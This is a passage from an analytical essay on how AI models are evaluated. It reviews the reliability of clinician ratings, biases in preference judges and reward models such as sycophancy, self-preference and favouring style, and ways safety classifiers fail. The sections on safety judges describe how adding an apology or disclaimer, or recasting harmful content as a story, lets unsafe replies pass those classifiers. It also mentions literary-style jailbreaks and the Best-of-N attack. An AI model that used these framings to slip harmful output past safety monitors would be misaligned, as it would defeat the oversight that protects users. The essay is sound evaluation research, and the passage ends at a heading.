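Comparing votes with safety scores assumes that the safety scores are reliable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers about mental health using the same instructions and criteria. The psychiatrists' agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers), ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum.

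The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where a wrong answer could do the most damage. Some consistently gave higher scores than others, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. In interviews, they described different but coherent approaches to treatment. One put immediate safety first, another tried to keep the person engaged, and another gave more weight to culture. An average of their scores would match none of these approaches.

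MOOVE also uses a five-point scale. If stricter clinicians happened to rate GPT-OSS and more lenient ones rated Gemini 2.5 Flash, that could explain some of the gap between the two models' failure rates. The platform records who gave each score, so the researchers could estimate how strict each clinician is and adjust for it.

Specialists agreed much more closely in *First, do NOHARM*. The study based 100 cases on real questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and listed 4,249 things a doctor might do in response, such as ordering a urine culture. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. For actions that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate, all three ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time. Random ratings would do so about 19% of the time. Jafari and colleagues measured agreement differently,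 and the NOHARM cases came from fields such as cardiology and dermatology, where guidelines may be clearer than in psychiatry. Judging one concrete action is probably also easier than judging a whole answer.

The researchers then scored each model's answers to the same cases by the actions they recommended or left out, so a pleasant tone did not raise the score. Depending on the model, 2.9% to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, compared with 37% for a doctor who did nothing. The researchers graded omissions so strictly that an answer could lose points for a step it only implied.

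Omissions are also difficult for voters to catch. A clinician comparing two answers may notice a missing test if the other answer recommends it, but if both leave it out, the clinician has to think of it unprompted. Clinicians may also miss a step that an answer does recommend. In a randomised study of 101 American doctors, also in *First, do NOHARM*, access to an AI assistant improved the doctors' treatment plans, but they often left out appropriate steps that the assistant had suggested.

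## Automated judges that predict human preference

Clinicians' ratings are expensive, and even Arena, with its many volunteers, needs days to collect enough votes on a new model. Developers therefore often use a preference judge, a language model or reward model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Unlike judges that assess whether an answer is harmful, a preference judge only imitates human taste.

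### How raters' taste reaches the judge

One way to build a preference judge is to train a reward model on votes, using the Bradley-Terry formula with scores for individual answers instead of whole models. Training makes the scores predict the votes better, whatever the reason for each vote. If voters tend to choose confident falsehoods, the reward model learns to give those falsehoods high scores.

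Alternatively, a developer can ask an existing language model to compare answers, try several models and sets of instructions, and keep whichever combination agrees best with people's votes. The votes then determine which judge the developer uses, even though the developer doesn't train the judge on them. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the automatic benchmark Arena-Hard, measured how well benchmarks agreed with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 20 leading models. On its scale, a benchmark that confidently reversed the voters' order for every pair of models would score −1.

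A judge can agree closely with voters because it makes the same mistakes. Suppose voters pick the more accurate answer in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that always picks the more accurate answer agrees with them 80 times. A judge that agrees with them 90 times must have repeated at least 10 of their 20 mistakes, yet a developer who selects for agreement would choose it over the accurate judge. This isn't a problem when the choice is between two poems, because the judge is meant to predict the voters' taste.

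### Answers that differ in one feature

Judges can also exaggerate people's tastes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add one of these features. To add jargon, for example, it turned "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" into a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Because a rewrite may also change other things, they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again without the feature and compared the two rewrites, which should both contain any general polish from GPT-4o.

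For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two measures for each judge:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the answer with the added feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the judge and the human majority prefer different answers.

A judge that copied people perfectly would have no miscalibration, and its skew would equal theirs.

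Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

Some of this disagreement is probably noise, since the answers in a pair were very similar and only three people judged each one. The skew helps to separate noise from bias. On average, the reward models' skew differed from people's by 20.5 percentage points. If a is the share of disagreements in the direction of that difference and b is the share in the opposite direction, then

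a + b = 39.4 and a − b = 20.5

so a is about 30 and b about 9.5. Random disagreement would go equally often in both directions. About half of the 39.4% is therefore systematic, and the rest could be noise.

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the cause of these biases in 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers had list formatting, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The reward models favoured lists about as much as people did in the test, so this bias mostly reflected a human preference. People had chosen the answer with jargon in only 54.4% of the training examples, but the reward models favoured jargon far more often than the human judges did.

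When used as judges, the language models Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose the sycophantic answer in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models favored it slightly less often than people did.

Across the five features, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. On average, people mildly disliked features that made the reward model more likely to choose a response. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, which obscures the difference in sign.

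A judge can exaggerate a human preference even if it has learned the votes correctly. Suppose a reward model learns that people choose jargon 54.4% of the time when the answers are otherwise equal. It then gives the answer with jargon a slightly higher score in every such pair. Skew depends only on which score is higher, so the judge's skew is 100%. If three people each chose jargon with a probability of 54.4%, the majority would choose it in only about 57% of pairs. A developer who uses only the judge's verdicts would therefore always pick the answer with jargon in such pairs, although people prefer it only slightly. Using the predicted probability avoids this if it is accurate.

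To correct the reward models, the researchers added new training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward model to prefer the other answer. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference in skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

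Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the correction made the reward models dislike flattery even more than people did. This is worse by the paper's measure, but a developer who wants an honest chatbot might prefer it, since people's fondness for flattery caused the problem with the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

### Style and factual errors in Arena-Hard

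Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether judges' preferences correspond to knowledge, safety and the ability to follow instructions. They began with Arena-Hard, where the standard judge was a version of GPT-4 that compared each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. For eight leading models, they compared the results with Chatbot Arena votes and with HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests that have answer keys:

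| Correlation with | Chatbot Arena votes | Arena-Hard judge |
|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| LiveBench | 0.65 | 0.51 |

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the votes, so it imitated voters fairly well. But the votes matched the answer keys better than the judge did, which suggests that the judge lost some of the votes' information about correctness. Eight models are too few to be sure, because a correlation of 0.68 in a sample that small is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.94.

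The researchers then combined 19 existing tests with more than 150,000 questions into a benchmark called SOS-Bench. They report that the judge's preferences did not correlate with the benchmark's measures of safety, knowledge or instruction following. Their table does not support a claim that strong, and the choice of models may partly explain the weak relationship. Many were versions of Llama 3 8B with different final training, so they probably knew much the same things and differed mainly in how they answered. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found the same pattern when training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate on Arena-Hard but left its exam score almost unchanged. The SOS-Bench result is therefore most relevant to a developer choosing between variants of one model.

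Feuer and colleagues asked the judge for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on five criteria, to find out what it was responding to. Across four judges, the average correlation between the criterion score and the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. The researchers conclude that judges give style the most weight. However, each judge produced all six verdicts, so its style score may just repeat its overall impression, as with the clinicians who both voted and scored. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so safety had little chance to affect the ranking.

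A further experiment is more convincing because it changed the answers. The researchers took the answers of the top-scoring model, altered all of them in one way at a time, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as much as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

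If the original answers had won 50% of comparisons, the answers with a false fact would have won 43.5% and the sarcastic ones 2%. The comparison is a little unfair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the false fact only one. But safety evaluators often need to catch a single error, such as a wrong dose in an otherwise good answer. Without human votes on the altered answers, we can't tell whether the judge copied voters' leniency towards errors or was more lenient than they are.

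Newer evidence supports the finding that presentation influences judges. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026) describes a preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University that changed five features of presentation. On average, 28.6% of verdicts flipped. GPT-4o flipped 39.4% of its verdicts when the answers were rewritten as comprehensive lists. Some verdicts change at random, so these figures would be easier to interpret with the share that flip when a judge sees the same pair twice.

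### Judges that prefer their own answers

Language models can also favour their own answers when they act as judges. In Arena's September 2026 study, AI judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people did. If people chose a model's answers in 40% of comparisons, for instance, the same model as a judge would choose them in 68%. The comparison with people is necessary because a good model should often win, even when it is the judge. But treating the whole gap as bias assumes that people are right, and a judge might correctly prefer its own answer where voters were misled by a wrong answer that looked better.

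Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, avoided this assumption by using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. They had 11 models judge their own answers against those of seven others, showing each pair in both orders. Models that solved more problems were better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. In pairs of answers to mathematics problems where exactly one was correct, when Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time. Chen and colleagues call a model's preference for its own correct answer legitimate self-preference, and conclude that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are correct.

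When the same model judged its own wrong answer against a correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the factual questions.

These results are compatible because the model's answer was rarely the incorrect one. Suppose its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs, and it chooses its own answer in all 96. If it also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four pairs, or about 3.4 times, its self-preference is legitimate in 96 of 99.4 cases, or 96.6%. But a judge that always chose its own answer without reading either one would score 96%. The legitimate share therefore mostly reflects how good the model is at mathematics, and the 86% is a better guide to whether it can catch its own errors.

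Even the 86% may overstate self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem is likely to misjudge any answer to it, so it might choose another model's wrong answer almost as often as its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a confound from tests of self-preference could cut measurement error by 89.6%. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the usual measures mix self-preference with the quality of the answers. The 70% in Arena's study is therefore better read as a gap between AI judges and voters than as a measure of unjustified bias.

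Part of the effect probably comes from judges recognising their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models could often tell their own text from that of others, and that training them to do this better increased their self-preference. In Mahbub and Feng's *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2026), replacing a few words with synonyms to disguise the author reduced self-preference, but it returned when the researchers removed the differences in style more thoroughly. This suggests that judges also respond to similarities in content.

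Stopping a model from judging itself is not enough, because Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, found that judges also favour related "student" models, including members of the same model family. In Chen and colleagues' mathematics, factual and programming tests, letting the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful kind of self-preference. But ordinary questions to a chatbot rarely have an answer key that would show whether the remaining bias is harmful.

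### Arena's scores before the votes arrive

On 30 July 2026, Arena introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a score before enough people have voted on it. Arena trained a reward model on millions of its users' votes. To score a new model, Arena has it answer real prompts from the site that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt, and Arena turns the difference into a partial vote. If the reward model is accurate, an answer that people would prefer 54% of the time counts as 0.54 of a win. Arena then combines these partial votes with the human votes on other models and calculates the ranking as usual. It labels the result "AutoEval" and updates it once enough people have voted.

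Partial votes are sensible because they avoid turning a slight preference into a unanimous one. AutoEval also predicts votes well. Arena trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the scores from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-rated one over 90% of the time, and when they were more than 15 points apart, it always did.

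AutoEval can hardly be better evidence of truthfulness than the votes it imitates. In the first section's invented example, voters preferred a false, confident answer 54% of the time because most missed the error. If AutoEval predicted those votes perfectly, it would reproduce the 54% and give the model with the false answers the same 28-point lead within an hour.

In Arena's fact-check, models' popularity correlated only weakly with their accuracy, which also limits how well AutoEval can measure accuracy. If that correlation were 0.3 and AutoEval scores had a 0.98 correlation with the votes, the correlation between AutoEval scores and accuracy would have to lie between about 0.10 and 0.48. So AutoEval's high correlation with the votes doesn't show that a high AutoEval score is good evidence of accuracy.

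Arena's reward model predicts votes 8% to 10% more accurately than language-model judges such as GPT-5. Arena explains that many of its prompts are hard and neither answer is clearly better, and that the reward model still captures what people prefer in such cases. But voters in these cases may struggle to judge the content and choose by style, so some of the improvement could come from predicting stylistic taste more accurately.

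Arena suggests using AutoEval to pick the most promising models from a large pool before a full evaluation with human voters. This could make it much easier to select variants in the way described in the Llama 4 section. A developer with 27 equally truthful variants could choose the one with the most popular style without waiting for votes. Repeated selection may also favour variants that the reward model overrates, so the correlation of 0.98 may not hold for models chosen this way. Later human votes would reveal if people like a variant less than the reward model predicted, but not errors that both people and the reward model miss.

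### Debiasing a judge against human labels

Researchers have proposed many ways to make language-model judges less biased. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine, including a plain prompt as the baseline. He first measured how much formatting mattered, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and bold text. He defines style bias as

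b = P(judge prefers Markdown) − P(judge prefers plain prose)

A judge that calls every pair a tie has a bias of 0, and one that always prefers Markdown has a bias of 1. Of the five judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest bias, at 0.76, and GPT-4o the smallest, at 0.10. GPT-4o's low bias is consistent with its high flip rate in the Microsoft and Yonsei preprint, because flips towards lists and flips away from them partly cancel out in the bias score.

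Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every automated judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Most of the judges seem to exaggerate this human preference too, though 30 pairs give only a rough estimate of it.

Other biases were smaller or less consistent. The judges showed little bias towards the answer presented first, a bias that earlier studies had stressed. Three of the five favoured answers padded with extra words, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version.

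The strategy that most improved agreement with people combined three measures. The judge scores each answer on five criteria, reasons step by step, and judges the pair twice with the order reversed. If the two verdicts differ, the result is a tie. Soumik tested it on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and on LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive:

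| Judge | Style bias, plain prompt | MT-Bench agreement, plain → combined | LLMBar accuracy, plain → combined | LLMBar accuracy, step-by-step only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 66.0% → 65.5% | 83.5% → 76.5% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 63.5% → 71.0% | 80.0% → 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 58.0% → 69.5% | 74.0% → 78.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 65.0% → 69.5% | 66.5% → 53.5% | 70.5% |
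| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 65.0% → 65.7% | 73.4% → 65.3% | 76.4% |

The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, the largest gain on MT-Bench, but it also raised Claude's style bias from 0.68 to 0.73. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised agreement by about 7 points and lowered the style bias to 0.49. A developer who looked only at agreement would choose the combined strategy and get the judge that is more influenced by formatting.

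Scoring judges by their agreement with people can penalise a judge for being unbiased. Suppose that people choose the formatted answer in 57% of pairs with identical content and never declare a tie. A judge that always chooses the formatted answer agrees with them 57% of the time. A judge that chooses at random agrees 50% of the time, and one that correctly calls every pair a tie never agrees.

Whether the combined strategy helped Llama depends on the test. It raised Llama's agreement with human preferences by 4.5 points but lowered its accuracy on LLMBar by 13 points. Some of that loss comes from how ties are scored. If Llama's verdict changes when the order of the answers is reversed, the result is a tie, which LLMBar always counts as wrong even though one of the two verdicts was correct. An evaluator might prefer a tie to a confident mistake, but a tie still fails to identify the worse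 answer.

A judge could have a strong style bias and still be accurate. With the plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest style bias and also the highest accuracy on LLMBar, while GPT-4o had almost no style bias but was less accurate. Gemini may use formatting mainly to choose between answers it rates as equally good. If so, the bias would have little effect when Gemini detects an error in one answer, but when it misses the error, it would rate the answers as equal and choose by formatting.

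Tests with known answers are therefore a better way to evaluate a judge of factual accuracy, and some newer work uses them. *Chain-of-Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on four factual datasets, with a second model checking the first judge's reasoning before giving the final verdict. GPT-4o was the best checker for three of the four biases studied, including deference to authority and to majority opinion, but GLM-5 was the best for sycophancy. Kimi-K2.5 resisted several of the biases best when it judged alone, but it was weak at correcting another model's biased reasoning. A developer would have to test each combination of judge and checker for the relevant bias, using questions with known answers.

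## Automated safety judges and the wording of the answer

A safety judge is a language model or classifier that decides whether an answer is harmful. Unlike a preference judge, it applies a standard other than people's taste. Some safety judges, such as Meta's Llama Guard family of classifiers, compare a single answer with a written definition of harm. Others read two answers to the same request and pick the safer one. A general model such as GPT-4o can do either if a researcher gives it a rubric, or set of grading instructions.

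Researchers use verdicts on single answers to calculate an attack success rate, the share of a model's answers to harmful requests that the judge labels unsafe. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026), the rate was 3.84% for harmful requests in plain wording. Researchers use verdicts on pairs of answers to calculate a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge calls a model's answer safer. Both scores feed into safety rankings, whose readers rarely see the answers. Ulurmak and Kurban add that rates from different publications are hard to compare because organisations use different judges and allow attackers different numbers of attempts.

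Many automated safety judges give different verdicts on answers that differ only in wording. The verdicts should be the same, because a definition of harm concerns what an answer contains.

### Apologies and the safer of two answers

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as judges of which of two answers is safer. Trained annotators wrote 576 prompts on five kinds of harm, including self-harm and misinformation, and labelled 2,303 pairs of answers. The researchers then altered answers in ways that shouldn't affect safety, such as by adding an apology or a fake source, or rewriting them to be longer.

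In one test, the judge compared an answer with an altered copy of itself, so the correct verdict was always a tie. The score is the percentage of verdicts for the altered copy minus the percentage for the original. In a more realistic test, the judge compared answers from two different models, and the researchers measured how far a model's win rate moved when they altered all its answers. These are the results for apologies with seven of the judges:

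| Judge | Preference for the apologetic copy | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 points |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 points |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 points |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 point |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 | −8 points |

According to the paper's summary, apologies can shift a judge's preferences by up to 98%. That figure is for GPT-4 Turbo, which rated nearly every answer with an apology safer than an otherwise identical answer without one. The results table gives 97 for the same test.

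The 15-point effect is a better guide to what could happen in a ranking. It is smaller because answers from two models usually also differ in substance, which gives the judge another basis for choosing. It would raise a model's win rate from 50% to 65% only if every answer contained the apology. If a fifth did, the increase would probably be closer to 3 points.

Extra length changed win rates by at most 2 points, and in the test with copies, most of the judges affected by length chose the shorter version. A fake source lowered win rates by up to 8 points and never raised them. The order of the answers had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but an evaluator can cancel it by showing each pair in both orders.

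Agreement with human annotators was a poor predictor of which judges would resist these changes. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often (71%) but strongly favored answers with apologies, while apologies barely changed the verdicts of Command R Plus, which was among the judges that agreed least (62%). Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant work for Cohere, which makes both Command R models, though they report the smaller model's faults as plainly as those of other companies' models. The agreement figures are probably too low for all the judges, because annotators were encouraged to choose the higher-quality answer when two were equally safe, whereas the judges were instructed to call a tie.

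The researchers also tried juries, in which several judges vote and the majority decides. The best jury combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Claude favoured the second answer it read and Llama the first, by similar amounts, so their biases could offset each other. This jury was much steadier than most single judges, but apologies still swayed it, as expected when two of its three members favoured them (Claude and Llama).

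### The same harm told as a story

Judges built specially for safety have problems with wording too. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 answers, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each one as a bullet list, a news report and a story. They then had people label the rewritten answers afresh, without access to the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones in 99% to 100% of cases. Four safety classifiers judged the originals and the stories as follows:

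| Judge | Missed harms, original | Missed harms, story | False alarms, original | False alarms, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

The rate of missed harms rose by 24 percentage points for HarmBench, 20 for ShieldGemma and 10 for WildGuard. The paper's text gives 12 for WildGuard, which is apparently the new rate rather than the increase. Each percentage comes from only 50 answers. WildGuard's rise from one missed answer to six could be chance, but HarmBench's rise from six to eighteen is hard to attribute to chance.

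The three judges that missed more harm in stories also wrongly flagged fewer safe ones, so they were flagging fewer answers overall, safe and unsafe alike. HarmBench flagged 55% of the original answers and 39% of the story versions, although half of each set was unsafe. Llama Guard 3, the fourth judge, flagged slightly more of the story versions than of the originals. Bullet lists made all four judges slightly more accurate.

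Rewriting instructions as a story may make them vaguer, and a yes-or-no label wouldn't show the difference. People could reasonably call both versions harmful even if the story would be less useful to someone who wanted to act on it.

### Additions that leave the answer untouched

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, avoided that problem by leaving the wording of each reply exactly as it was. They took 600 published replies to harmful requests, 300 that complied and 300 that refused, and placed one of nine fixed texts before or after each reply. Six of the texts could make a harmful reply sound responsible, and three could make a refusal sound dangerous.

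Their flip rate counts only replies that the judge had originally got right, and gives the share of those verdicts that changed. They also had most judges assess the same unaltered reply three times, to see how often a judge contradicts itself for no reason. A flip rate below this level of self-disagreement is indistinguishable from noise. For harmful replies, the most damaging addition for each judge had these effects:

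| Judge | Highest flip rate | Self-disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general rubric | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, content-only rubric | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Llama Guard 4 had a second weak spot, with a flip rate of 8.3%, so the serious flip rates ranged from 8% to 20% and occurred in two judges. The study also included a simple keyword filter as a baseline. Repeating the judgement doesn't solve the problem. When the researchers had Llama Guard 4 judge the replies that produced its 12.3% flip rate three times, 11.9% flipped every time.

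OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a classifier that reasons before it answers, did not exceed 1.2% with any of the nine additions. Zhou and colleagues call it immune, which is slightly too strong, because its results are too noisy to rule out a real effect of about one percentage point.

The additions with the largest effects changed more than the tone. For instance, a brief refusal before a harmful reply adds a claim about the message, even though the harmful part remains in full. When Zhou and colleagues counted only additions that made no new claim, the average flip rate fell to 2.1% for GPT-4o-mini with the general rubric and 1.7% for Llama Guard 4, so style alone explains a small part of the result. The verdicts were still wrong, since a reader could use the harmful content either way. Human checks of 100 flips confirmed 90 as judge errors and traced the other ten to mistaken labels in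 the source data, though one of the two annotators was a co-author of the paper.

Some additions made judges stricter. When a disclaimer came first, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful replies that it had missed in their original form. The general-purpose judges in the study were small or mid-sized models, so the rates may not apply to the strongest current models.

### How a change of style can look like greater safety

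Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers to harmful requests, and 385 of them, or 3.85%, are unsafe. An automated judge misses 20% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones. It therefore flags 308 unsafe answers and 192 safe ones, so the measured unsafe rate is 5.0%.

The developer then changes the model's style but not the content it will produce, and the share of unsafe answers the judge misses rises by 24 points to 44%, the same rise as with HarmBench and the stories. The judge now flags 216 unsafe answers and the same 192 safe ones, so the reported unsafe rate is 4.1%. With 10,000 answers before and after the change, the drop is about three standard errors, so it would look like a solid improvement even though the model is no safer.

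*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* rewrote its harmful requests in literary styles and found that the attack success rate jumped to 55%. If models answer literary requests in a literary style, a judge that overlooks harm in stories would understate the increase.

Statisticians have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language-model judges. Let r be the true unsafe rate, p the rate the judge reports, m the share of unsafe answers it misses and f the share of safe answers it wrongly flags. The reported rate is made up of harms caught and false alarms:

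p = r × (1 − m) + (1 − r) × f

Solving for r gives

r = (p − f) / (1 − m − f)

Before the change of style, p is 5.0%, m is 20% and f is 2%, so the formula gives 3.0% / 0.78 = 3.85%, the true value.

After the change, a developer who still uses the old value of m gets about 2.7%. Unsafe answers now appear to have fallen by 31%, compared with 18% in the raw figures, so the correction has made the mistake worse. This happens because the formula subtracts the false alarms, which stayed the same and made the raw fall look smaller. Dividing by 0.78 also enlarges the drop from 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points, and a weaker judge would enlarge it more because the denominator would be smaller.

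Lee and colleagues state that the formula requires a judge's error rates for safe and for unsafe answers to be the same in the human-labelled sample as in the answers under test. The formula still works if the new answers are unsafe more often than the labelled ones, but not if they are harder for the judge to assess. The researchers name length and style as features that may influence judgements. If the developer measured m again on the restyled answers and found 44%, the formula would return the correct figure of 3.85%. This requires new human labels for every style that affects the judge, and someone must first suspect that the style has an effect.

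Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a judge's errors can differ a great deal between two models. He had judges mark exam answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong, and calculated the formula's denominator separately for each model. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large marked biology answers, it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. In one of the two subjects, using the same correction for both models reversed the comparison and produced a confidence interval that wrongly favoured the weaker model. The same arithmetic applies to safety judgments, although Fiedler tested only exam answers. He recommends publishing the denominator for each model and the difference between them.

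Measuring missed harms also takes a lot of labelling. If 3.85% of answers are truly unsafe, someone has to label about 2,600 randomly chosen answers to find 100 unsafe ones, and even then the estimate of m has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Labelling only the answers that the judge flagged would take less work, but it can't show what the judge missed.

The formula doesn't work when failures are very rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction on a different task, notes that it is not valid when the reported rate is below the false-alarm rate. With f at 2% and a reported rate of 1.5%, the estimate would be negative. Reported rates slightly above f aren't much more informative. If the true rate doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the reported rate in this example rises only from 2.08% to 2.16%, a change few evaluations could detect.

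A report of zero faults can also be uninformative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed judge for AI agents that handle transactions. The judge recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people had identified, and reported no faults at all in one batch. The paper argues that such a result can't put a limit on the true fault rate without independent human data. If human data shows that a judge reliably catches 20% of faults, and the judge flags none in 1,000 cases, the true rate is probably below 1.5%.

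### False alarms over many attempts

Judge errors can make a model look more dangerous, too. Some attacks send many variations of a harmful request, and evaluators usually count the attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If each of 100 attempts produces a safe answer and the judge has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

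1 − 0.98^100 = 87%

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that an automated judge overstated the success of Best-of-N, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts. In one comparison of attacks, Best-of-N had the highest success rate according to the judge. When the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that people also considered harmful, Best-of-N came last. They suggest collecting several flagged answers for each request before declaring an attack successful.

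The paper takes its title from a harsher finding, that four safety judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. People had labelled 6,642 answers that four open models gave under five kinds of attack. But they only labelled answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which excluded most plain refusals, the easiest answers to judge. If 90 in 100 answers were refusals, a judge that recognised all of them and was right about 55% of the rest would be 95.5% accurate overall. The labellers also counted partial compliance and instructions that wouldn't work in practice as harmful, so a judge designed to flag only usable instructions would disagree with them even when it applied its own definition correctly.

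The study is better evidence about false alarms than about accuracy in general. The paper reports that 1,437 of the flagged answers were harmful and 5,205 were harmless, but it swaps the two percentages. If the counts are right, 78% of the first judge's alarms in this sample were false. The researchers also found requests on which the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong, which is another reason not to rely on a jury.

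### Voters and safety judges compared

Human voters and safety judges share a weakness, in that the presentation of an answer can affect a verdict that ought to depend on its content. They often favour different features, though:

| Feature | People who vote on answers | Safety judges |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or apology | Refusals lose heavily | Most judges that compared answers favoured an apology, and one disliked it |
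| Extra length | Longer answers tend to win | Almost no effect on win rates |
| Sources | More citations help, even irrelevant ones | A fake source had no effect or lowered the score |
| Confident tone | Helps, and can hide errors | Not tested in these studies |

The results for voters and judges in the first row are not fully comparable. Voters were reacting to refusals that gave them nothing, while the judges saw apologies attached to otherwise unchanged answers. Nobody has measured how voters react to such apologies. Voters also choose the better answer, whereas safety judges choose the safer one.

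Voters and automated judges answer different questions, which may explain much of the difference in their preferences. Long answers are often more helpful, and apologetic ones are often safe because models tend to apologise when they refuse. Length and apology are therefore reasonable clues to helpfulness and safety, but they mislead when an answer is long without being helpful or apologetic without being safe. These two distortions arise in similar ways but don't generally favour the same answers, and an evaluator can't assume that they cancel out. A model could score well with both groups by giving long, apologetic answers.

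Human preferences may explain some of the judges' biases, since raters' taste can pass into a judge through its training. Bharadwaj and colleagues' analysis of the training data supports this explanation for the reward models' bias toward lists, but much less for their bias toward jargon.

No comparable evidence exists for the safety judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges have learned to associate apologies with safety, but they didn't examine any judge's training data. If training on preferences were the main cause, we would expect the judges to favour longer answers, and they didn't. Pasch's suspicion that safety training makes judges lenient towards refusals is also untested. Classifiers may miss harms in stories because they saw few harmful stories in training, rather than because of anyone's preferences. A direct test would train two copies of one judge on the same labelled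 answers, with the apologies removed from one set, and then compare how the copies respond to apologies.

### The case for safety judges

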